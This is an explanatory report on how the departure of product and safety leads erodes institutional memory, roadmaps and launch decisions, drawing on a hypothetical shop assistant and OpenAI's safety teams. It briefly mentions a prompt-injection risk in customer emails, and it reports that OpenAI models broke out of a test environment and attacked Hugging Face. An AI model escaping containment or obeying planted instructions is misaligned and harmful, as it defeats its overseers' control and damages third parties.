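# How leadership turnover and lost institutional memory affect safety in AI product teams

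## What product and safety leads know, and how often they leave

Turnover is people leaving their posts, whether they resign, lose the job or transfer within the same company. Institutional memory is what an organisation knows about its past decisions, promises, failures and systems. Some of it is recorded and the rest is remembered by people who were there, so turnover can erode it. This is an old problem in engineering and management research, but it matters particularly in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies grow fast, staff change employers often, and a product's safety may depend on judgements that only a few people have ever had to make.

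The product lead and the safety lead matter most. The product lead decides what the team builds and when to release it. The safety lead is responsible for testing the system's risks, setting safeguards, and advising on or approving the release. Titles vary, and in a small company one person may do both jobs.

### One feature, from idea to release

If an online shop wants an AI assistant to draft replies to customers' emails, the product lead puts the idea on the roadmap, the team's plan of what it will build, in what order and with which staff and computing power. This is a trade-off, since engineers who work on the assistant are not improving the shop's search page. The safety lead works out how the assistant could do harm. It might promise a refund that the shop does not give, or copy one customer's address into a reply to another. A customer might hide instructions in an email to make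 the assistant reveal a discount code.

The team next runs a pilot, a deployment limited in users, time or purpose, to learn whether the system should go into wider use. Twenty support agents try the assistant for six weeks and read every draft before sending it. The drafts are good except on refunds, where the assistant sometimes offers too much. So the safety lead asks for a rule that any draft offering more than €50 goes to a supervisor. The product lead agrees, drops a plan for automatic refunds, and promises the support department that the agents will keep checking drafts until after a second trial.

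The company then makes its launch decision, which covers the release, who must approve it and who can stop it. From that day the assistant is in production, meaning regular use on which real users or operations depend. The files now contain the €50 rule, the test scores and a signature, but may well omit the argument for setting the limit at €50 rather than €100 and the promise to the support department.

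Companies that build the most capable models follow the same steps but produce more documents. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

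### Authority, relationships and knowledge

A lead who leaves takes away authority, working relationships and knowledge, and a company can replace the first much faster than the other two.

Authority is the right to decide, for instance to keep an item on the roadmap or to refuse a release. It belongs to the post, so a company can transfer it quickly. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes such a handover. In August 2026, chief executive Demis Hassabis announced that he would step back from day-to-day control, with operations going to chief technology officer Koray Kavukcuoglu. Authority lapses if the post stays empty, or if the company divides it among several people and none of them can refuse a release as a whole.

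Working relationships don't transfer with the job. The shop's safety lead knows which engineer will answer a message on a Sunday, and the head of support trusts her because she once delayed a release at his request. Her successor will get the title and the right to approve releases, but will have to build new relationships with both colleagues.

How much knowledge a team keeps when someone leaves depends on whether that knowledge is explicit or tacit. People can codify explicit knowledge, such as the €50 rule, in documents, diagrams or code. Tacit knowledge is in a person's head and practice, and is hard to put into writing or even speech. The safety lead uses tacit knowledge when she senses that a polite, slightly vague draft is about to promise something false, and she may be unable to explain what she noticed.

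The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described four ways in which knowledge passes between these forms, and the software researcher Martin Robillard uses their model in his 2021 study of departures, Robillard, in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*. At the shop they would look like this:

- *Socialisation* passes tacit knowledge directly from one person to another. A new tester sits beside the safety lead, reads drafts with her and gradually starts to stop at the same ones.
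- *Externalisation* turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The safety lead writes a guide to suspicious drafts, with examples.
- *Combination* links pieces of explicit knowledge. A colleague merges the guide with the complaints log and the privacy rules into one release checklist.
- *Internalisation* turns explicit knowledge back into tacit knowledge through practice. A newcomer applies the checklist to real drafts until she no longer needs it.

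Socialisation and externalisation both need the person who has the knowledge. After she leaves, her colleagues can still combine her documents and learn from them, but they have only what she had already written down or shown to somebody. The weeks before a departure are therefore very important for passing on the rest.

### Three questions about a departure

Teams lose more knowledge from some departures than from others. Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies that sell or run business software, and collected 41 situations in which knowledge was lost because someone left a project. He sorted the situations by three questions, which apply easily to AI laboratories, although none of the three companies was one.

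**Was it permanent or temporary?** A departure is permanent when colleagues do not expect the person to return to the project. Most counts of turnover ignore temporary absences such as illness and holidays, but Robillard found that they can do similar damage if an urgent problem comes up in the meantime. A temporary absence can also become permanent. In April 2026 two senior OpenAI executives went on leave for health reasons (Bloomberg, *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave*, 2026), and one of them, Fidji Simo, gave up her post in July. A team that had saved its questions for her return would have waited three months without getting answers. Conversely, someone who seems to have left for good may return. Barret Zoph, who led enterprise sales at OpenAI, left in late 2024 for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, came back in early 2026 and left again five months later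 (Fortune, 2026).

**Was it sudden or anticipated?** Robillard calls a departure sudden if it defeats the normal expectations about passing knowledge on. Even two weeks' notice can be sudden by this standard, as in one developer's account of a departing colleague who had only recently built a function that the others now had to maintain. Dismissals tend to be sudden too. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and people dismissed this way rarely get a month to explain their test results. The departure of Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, in August 2026 looks more anticipated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked her in a blog post that also named the person who would carry on the work (quoted in Axios,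 *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

Leaders who keep some role at the company can still answer their old team's questions, but those who leave completely cannot. Hassabis stayed on as chairman of Google DeepMind, and Simo as a part-time adviser to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026, and as an employee of a direct competitor he can hardly advise his old team on Gemini's design.

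In Robillard's interviews, people who had transferred inside the company were often as unreachable as if they had resigned, even though everybody knew where to find them. Some were busy with a new project and left emails unanswered for weeks, and others had forgotten their earlier work. One software architect imagined asking a developer about a feature from ten years earlier and being asked, "what are you talking about?" Former colleagues also hesitated to ask. At one small company where nobody had moved, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours of work a month, and the team then discovered that it had forgotten things it had never documented.

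Internal moves of this kind are common in AI. Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, then moved after around five months to work on the implications of self-improving AI, The Next Web reported. A list of resignations would not include him. The team behind AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has lost people through both departures and reassignments. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company, and Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within a year.

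Robillard ranked the types of departure by how much knowledge he expected to be lost in each, but he did not measure the loss. When he sent the classification back to his 27 participants, nine replied. Eight agreed that it fitted their experience, and one strongly disagreed without giving a reason. The classification is best used as a checklist. It does correct the assumption that every departure is sudden, complete and permanent, which underlies the "bus factor", a common measure of how many departures a project could survive.

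### How often people leave AI companies

Published statistics on AI companies cover either whole workforces or small groups of senior people. Product and safety leads fall somewhere between, so neither kind of statistic gives all the information needed about them.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention as the share of new employees still at the company at the end of their second year. It relied on self-reported LinkedIn profiles and left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too young. Its figure for Meta covers the entire company. The employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures don't cover the exits of 2026.

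A newer analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which Nolan reported in August 2026, compares hires with exits among 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It excludes managers and executives, so it probably leaves out most leads. Figures for tenure, or how long current staff have been at a company, are weaker. The OpenAI figure comes from the data firm Live Data Technologies by way of Business Insider and TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026). The Anthropic figure is an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*.

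| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years (published May 2025) | 80% | 78% | 67% | 64% | SignalFire |
| Hires per exit, research and engineering (2025 unless stated) | 22 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 5.7 | 3 | Nolan |
| Time at the company | about 9 months (median, November 2026) | no figure | about 16 months (average, US staff, March 2026) | no figure | EconoTimes; TalentProfile |

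Rapid growth explains how Anthropic can have both the best retention in the table and the shortest tenure. If a company doubles its staff every nine months and nobody leaves, half of its people will always have joined within the past nine months, so the median tenure is nine months. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year, a rate that doubles the number in ln 2 / ln 2.52 ≈ 0.75 years, or nine months. Kedrosky's estimate of median tenure is also nine months. The two figures cover different groups of employees and the close match is partly luck, but a nine-month median is still not evidence that people are leaving.

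Short tenure weakens institutional memory whatever its cause. If half of a company's staff joined in the last nine months, only the other half can remember what nobody wrote down about earlier decisions. Losing one veteran then does more harm than it would at a company where most people have been around for years. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny, which took the quote from TechCrunch's report on his essay in The Atlantic. OpenAI had grown from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 4,000 by March 2026. Even if nobody had left in those years, someone who joined in spring 2023 would have been in roughly the longest-serving quarter of the staff.

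The hires-per-exit ratio also mixes growth with departures. A laboratory of 1,000 people that hires 1,100 and loses 200 in a year has a ratio of 5.5, while one of the same size that hires 100 and loses 50 has a ratio of 2. The second looks worse by this measure, although it lost a quarter as many people. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 three years later, which could reflect slower hiring as well as more exits.

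Counts of senior people show much more movement. The Next Web reported that Business Insider had counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, but it did not define "executive". The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 departures between April and mid-July alone, because it included heads of projects such as the video generator Sora. It listed separately two executives whose duties had changed, and it counted Simo as having left, although she remained an adviser. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported that at least 12 senior executives left in all of 2025.

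Six of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left by 11 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. The count covers only founders, whatever their roles at the time.

None of these tallies counts safety posts separately, but several at OpenAI changed hands in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July, the same month Scandinaro's role at Preparedness ended. Axios reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left by mid-August, after less than a year. Figures for the whole workforce can hide this kind of turnover. In 2024 Sherwood News traced 702 OpenAI employees who had signed a letter supporting the chief executive, Sam Altman, during the previous year's board crisis. The vast majority were still at the company, but most of the founders and half of the AI safety research team had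 left.

### Three ways to connect a departure with weaker safety

Suppose a safety lead leaves and the company's product harms somebody a few months later. The two events can be connected in three ways, so their order alone doesn't show that the departure caused the harm.

The departure may cause the weakness. At the online shop, the new safety lead sees that the €50 rule slows down replies, finds no reason for it in the files, and removes it. Showing that this happened would require evidence that the safeguard worked until the departure and that the failure came from losing something the former lead did or knew.

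Alternatively, one earlier change may cause both the departures and a decline in safety. In 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the main ChatGPT business, with a stock market listing in prospect. Several product leads left in April as the company shut down exploratory projects. In July it merged safety work into research, and Heidecke left during the merger. OpenAI presented the merger as a way to give safety a more direct part in launch decisions, in a statement quoted by The Next Web. If safety at OpenAI did suffer afterwards, the reorganisation is at least as plausible a cause as Heidecke's absence.

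Finally, the person may leave because safety was already weak. Robinson gave this explanation himself, writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" from launch to launch that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, had resigned in March 2026 on "principle" over the company's partnership with the US Department of Defense, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. She objected to a decision the company had made while she was still there. Departures like these are symptoms, and outsiders can learn something from them about the company that they might otherwise miss.

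More than one explanation can apply to the same case. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders had left. That order fits the first explanation, but one of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which fits the last. Leike may have left because safety was becoming less of a priority, and the departure may then have weakened safety work further.

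Dates can sometimes rule out turnover as the cause of a safety failure. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to The Next Web, the breakout had run for months before anyone caught it, and the reported break-up of the Preparedness team came weeks later, at the end of July. The July departures therefore cannot have started it, although they may have affected how OpenAI dealt with the aftermath. The right remedy also depends on the cause. A thorough handover can prevent the loss of the €50 rule, but it does little against a reorganisation that takes away the safety lead's staff. Where safety was weak from the start, a handover passes the weakness on to the next person.

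## How a lead's departure changes the roadmap

Every item on a roadmap needs someone to defend it whenever the company allocates engineers and computing power. Safety work is especially likely to lose out because it often delays releases and brings in no revenue of its own. When its lead leaves, planned work can disappear without anyone deciding to cancel it. Sometimes a company cancels the work first and then loses the people who ran it, and outsiders can easily confuse the two situations.

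### How planned work disappears

At the online shop, the product lead promised to run a second trial of the email assistant before the support agents stop checking its drafts. The trial needs two engineers for four weeks. If the product lead leaves in March, the trial is still on the roadmap in April, but nobody at the planning meeting can explain why the shop should pay for it. Colleagues could notice the problem early because the trial has no named owner, its start date slips, and the head of support gets no answer when he asks about it.

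Managers then reassign the two engineers to the search page, which has a deadline. At a company that trains its own AI models, the scarce resource is often compute, meaning time on the specialised chips used to train and test models. Reassignment usually leaves better evidence than the loss of a sponsor, because budgets, staff lists and refused requests for chips are all dated.

A team without staff or compute has little reason to exist, so the company may dissolve it or reassign its members. New reporting lines and job titles show the change, but people may still disagree about what happened, as they do over the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

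Finally, a successor sets new priorities. The shop's new product lead has a target for reply times, and she drops the second trial. She may be right, because the trial could waste money if six months of complaints contain no false promises. The danger is that she drops it without knowing about the promise to the support department. The new roadmap would be the same whether or not she knew, and only handover notes or the minutes of the planning meeting could show which was the case.

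A lead's departure can have set off this process only if the refused requests and reassigned staff came after it. If they came before, the departure may still have made matters worse.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case. The company announced the team in July 2023, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, meaning how to make them follow human intentions. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at very large scale. The researchers would also search the system for harmful behaviour, and test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

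All this needed a great deal of compute. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It did not publish a schedule, and the team never got one either, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The source gave three possible readings. If the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounts to 100 units a year, they work out as follows:

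| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

The most generous reading is therefore worth four times as much as the others. It was also unclear which teams would get the compute. OpenAI promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so a strict reader could argue that the Superalignment team was never entitled to the full 20%.

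The team received very little compute on any reading. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with its work, and all said that it never got close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the figure at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Even if OpenAI's total compute had doubled by then, 2% of the larger total would be only 4 units in the table, below the 5 units of the middle reading. The figure fits the first year of the back-loaded schedule, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI adopted one, and the company dissolved the team after ten months, long before a fourth year could make up the difference.

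Kahn also reported that Superalignment got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

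Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike's public account was similar on the main point. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months.

### Which came first at Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. The refusals had begun well before then, so the resignations cannot have caused the shortfall.

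Sutskever had stopped working much earlier, however. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until May but never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team after November, so for the roadmap his departure dates from then.

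Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble over compute got worse after that month, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its share. This is good evidence that losing a sponsor hurt the team. A sixth source disagreed about the timing and said the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since a team that always struggled for compute would struggle more without its most influential member.

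The board crisis removed Sutskever from the team, but it also changed who held power at OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said that three board members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, lost their seats. Sutskever had also just tried to remove the chief executive. Even if he had returned to the team in December, he might not have had much influence left to use on its behalf.

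A shortage of resources seems to have contributed to Leike's departure. Leike was already having difficulty getting resources, and Sutskever's exit finally prompted the resignation, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Leike also wrote of a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over the company's core priorities, as quoted in Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

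The Decoder considered an explanation more favorable to the company. Managers may have concluded that superhuman AI was further away than the team believed and cut the team's resources, after which the researchers felt misunderstood and left. The cuts would also have come before the departures in this case. The Decoder found this explanation hard to reconcile with the views of John Schulman, the co-founder who took over Leike's role, on how soon AGI might arrive.

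### What happened to the staff and the plan

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Schulman became scientific lead for alignment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical methods for future ones. This was a change from the July 2023 plan, which had focused entirely on future systems, and OpenAI set it out only after both leads had resigned. That timing is consistent with their departure having influenced the change, but Altman and Brockman were already in charge before May and may have preferred this approach all along.

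In early August 2024, Schulman announced that he was moving to Anthropic, where Leike had also gone. OpenAI's alignment work had lost three leaders in less than three months, and Schulman had had little time to set his own priorities.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August, a loss of nearly half. His count covered the whole company, not just Superalignment. It was also a rough estimate by a critic of OpenAI who had left four months earlier. He saw no coordination in the exits and described people "individually giving up", although he could not speak for everybody's reasons. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety.

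The count doesn't show how many of the 14 left because the team had ended. Some may have left for the same reasons as Leike, regardless of what happened to the team. Some of the work also continued. Kokotajlo himself said that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. A project can continue this way after its team ends, but only if the new manager is willing to give it time.

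### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on policies to prepare the company and society for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that the team was disbanding. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the economic research group would move to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members would go to various teams, which Brundage did not name.

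Both announcements came on the same day, so we can't tell from them which decision came first. Brundage had once covered safety testing and current AI policy questions, but over time OpenAI narrowed his job to the handling of a possible superhuman AGI, while newly hired executives took over much of the policy work. Meyer suggested that losing the economists may have been the last straw, but Brundage did not confirm this. He said he left because of limits on what he could publish and because he hoped to be more convincing from outside the industry.

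In its statement on Brundage's departure, OpenAI praised his plan for independent research, and it offered him funding, compute and early access to models. None of this explains why the team had to end. A policy researcher at OpenAI later resigned too, citing Brundage's exit and the loss of the team. The departure and the dissolution therefore seem to have done further damage, whatever their cause.

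The case of Mission Alignment is simpler because its leader was still at the company when the team closed. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team, and in February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist" and did not resign until July, according to a Gizmodo timeline, so his resignation did not cause OpenAI to drop the team from its roadmap.

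OpenAI's Mission Alignment and Superalignment teams had different jobs, although journalists have called Mission Alignment the successor. Platformer described the newer team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit humanity. Seven people doing that could hardly replace Superalignment's 25 researchers, who were looking for ways to control superhuman systems.

OpenAI attributed the closure to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company and said that the members were doing similar work elsewhere, Data Phoenix reported. It did not disclose their new assignments. Achiam instead said that the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The two explanations are only partly compatible, because if the research was nearly finished, there was less of it left to continue elsewhere. Outsiders could check these explanations if they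 knew which projects had ended and which had new owners.

### Product plans that changed before their leaders did

On the product side, too, there is a question of whether the plan changed before or after the leader left. In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, its video generator. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, announced his departure a few weeks later, on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Based on the public record, the plan changed first. Peebles might have privately told his managers that he wanted to leave before they decided to close Sora, but nothing on record suggests it. The company's drive to cut back on "side quests" is enough to explain the closure.

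Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science and had earlier been chief product officer, announced his departure on the same day. The company was reorganising its products at the time, and the dates don't show whether its plans for science changed before he decided to leave.

OpenAI also changed its sales leadership after a change of strategy. That July, Brockman told reporters that he had spent the previous year on compute and building models, and was now concentrating on the "compute-powered economy". In August, OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, with Dali Rajic, the former president of the security company Wiz. Brockman said that the way OpenAI deployed its technology was changing rapidly and that Rajic would turn what the company had learned into "repeatable execution". A source close to the company told Axios that the departures that summer were a long-overdue removal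 of underperforming leaders. The accounts differ on whether the old leaders had failed or the job had changed, but in both, management chose to make the changes.

Dresser ran sales and did not decide what the product teams built, so her case is more relevant to commercial plans than to features. It shows how a company can change a plan by choosing a new leader, since OpenAI hired Rajic to carry out a strategy Brockman had already described. A thorough handover from Dresser could have helped with customers and contracts, but it would not have preserved the old strategy.

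A new lead who drops a safety item may therefore be following instructions. The shop's owners, for example, might hire the new product lead because she promises faster replies. The second trial would then have been at risk even if her predecessor had written a perfect handover note.

All six safety and product cases come from OpenAI during a period of very fast growth, so they can't show how often leaders at other companies leave before the plan changes. The clearest sign that a sponsor's absence mattered at OpenAI is still the testimony about Sutskever after November 2023.

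### Why so much depends on one person

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why one person's absence can matter so much. The study is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked, or had worked, on responsible AI in technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without that focus and described how they saw the ethics staff. The employers ranged from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

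The researchers contacted more than 150 people for interviews, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have had stronger views. The interviews also predate most of the recent growth in AI companies. They are good evidence of how this work gets done, but not of how often it fails.

Most interviewees said their colleagues were friendly and agreed with their aims, but they lacked a budget of their own and the authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, so if a team needed to relabel a dataset or test a model for fairness, the ethics worker often had to persuade the product manager to pay for it from the project's budget. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

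So they relied on personal influence. An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave would find out who had the most sway on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help the team build a better product. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to build support for their work one colleague at a time.

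This way of working is fragile when people leave. Dave's successor could inherit his slides and test results but would not know whom to invite to the meeting. Kate's successor might use the word "ethics" in the first email and lose the engineers' goodwill. If the agreement to run a fairness test depends on one product manager's trust in one colleague, the test can drop off the roadmap when either leaves.

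Reorganisations can have the same effect even when nobody leaves the company. Several interviewees mentioned how often their employers rearranged teams. James, a doctoral student, had three different bosses during a three-month internship. He could not get knowledge that would have helped him do the job better and avoid repeating projects that others had already tried. Ali and colleagues add that reorganisations could break up the relationships ethics workers depend on. This is plausible, but it is an inference in their account of reorganisations, and James, as an intern, had few long-standing relationships to lose. The evidence for lost knowledge is more direct, though it comes mainly from James's own experience.

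A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process, in which every new product went through an impact assessment at the start and sensitive products then needed a committee's approval. Under such a rule, the safety lead still has to argue about the result but no longer has to ask for a favour to get the assessment done. The work is therefore more likely to continue after the person who started it leaves.

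### The case for dissolving a central team

Dissolving a central safety team is not necessarily a step backwards. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Google and Meta have also spread safety staff across their companies, and that all three argue safety work should happen throughout a company rather than in one isolated team. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it can set the two groups against each other.

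The interviews by Ali and colleagues lend this some support. Ethics workers had their best experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, while their suggestions could still shape it. Teams often called them in after training a model, when any serious objection threatened the launch date. Central teams can also be hard to find, a problem that a safety specialist who sits with the product team every day would not have. The researchers asked ten product managers from among their own contacts at large technology companies whether they knew of a responsible AI team at their employer. Six replied, and only one knew of such a team, though this is a tiny sample.

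Placing safety staff in separate product teams could also make the work less dependent on a single lead. If ten safety researchers work in ten product teams, one resignation affects one product. If they work in a central team, losing one influential leader may weaken all ten projects, as Superalignment's members found when they lost Sutskever's support in arguments over compute.

Critics answer that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. When OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, as its head of safety systems was leaving, they similarly objected that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Specialists spread across teams also depend on managers whose main task is to ship products. Ten researchers in ten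 teams may each lose an afternoon a week to urgent product work, and nobody would see that the company had lost the equivalent of a full-time researcher.

The better arrangement probably depends on the kind of work. A test for false refunds belongs close to the team that builds the email assistant, because those engineers can fix the problem and the product can't work well without the test. Superalignment's research, by contrast, concerned systems that did not yet exist, so no product manager needed the results for the next release. Few people in a product team have a reason to support work like that, so it is likely to need its own budget and somebody senior to defend it.

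OpenAI has continued to fund alignment research since it closed the Superalignment team. It does such research in-house and, according to its own announcement, has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers created by the UK AI Security Institute. This suggests that the company did not simply give up on the subject. However, OpenAI has not published how much compute the former Superalignment members received in their new teams, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the original plan survived.

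## How a lead's departure changes launch decisions

A launch decision happens on a particular day, whereas an item can be dropped from a roadmap gradually over several planning meetings. It therefore matters who holds the safety post the week of the decision and whether that person can stop the release. OpenAI is again the main example, because it publishes its rules for launch decisions and reporters have reported the dates of most of the changes in two of its safety posts.

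### From test results to the power to stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk and needs safeguards during development.

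The process starts with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If staff need more evidence, they can add "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The automated tests will probably run whether or not anyone heads the team. A vacancy does more harm when a new feature needs a new test. If the online shop opens a Polish site, for example, someone has to think of checking whether the email assistant also promises refunds in Polish. An interim head can repeat the existing tests, but may hesitate to pay for a long study that her successor might not want. When several people share the post, each can test one subject well, but no one is clearly responsible for dangers that combine two subjects.

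Staff then write an assessment. A Capabilities Report gives the scores and anything that should affect how people read them. A Safeguards Report covers the ways the release could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. Someone who has run the tests for two years may know that last spring's low score came from a faulty setup. A newcomer or interim head could easily copy the score without mentioning the fault. If three subject leads each write an assessment, somebody still has to judge the combined risk.

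The recommendation comes from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. Without a head of safety, the committee can still meet and subject leads can each explain their own part, but it lacks the person best placed to explain weak evidence.

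The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, approves or refuses a launch. This person can decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster", so an empty safety post doesn't hold up a launch. At the shop, where the safety lead has to sign the release form, a vacancy would block every release until the owners gave someone else the right to sign, and they would soon feel pressure to fill the post. At a company where the safety lead only gives advice, releases can continue and people outside may not notice the gap. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the harsher conclusion stated in its title.

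The board holds the last power to stop a launch. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). But the committee has also had turnover. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that only two of the five senior employees who sat on it when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025. Altman had left the committee too, which arguably made it more independent. Outside directors rely on staff to tell them about problems. An interim head who hopes for the permanent job might be more cautious about going to the directors than one who doesn't want it, because they have more to lose.

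The first version of these rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave much of the work to a Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, sent a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board, and could request an urgent review. The 2025 version keeps the urgent review but drops the monthly report and does not mention a Preparedness team. OpenAI also gave less priority to its planned yearly safety drills, meant to build "muscle memory" for emergencies, and chose to rely on continuous testing. The newer rules suit a company that reorganises often, because they still work when a team disappears. But OpenAI can now leave the team leaderless, or even empty, without breaking a published rule.

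### One-year terms on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve renewable one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. In April 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years and led the group for two months. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under the group, and that her work included every judgement about which safeguards were necessary.

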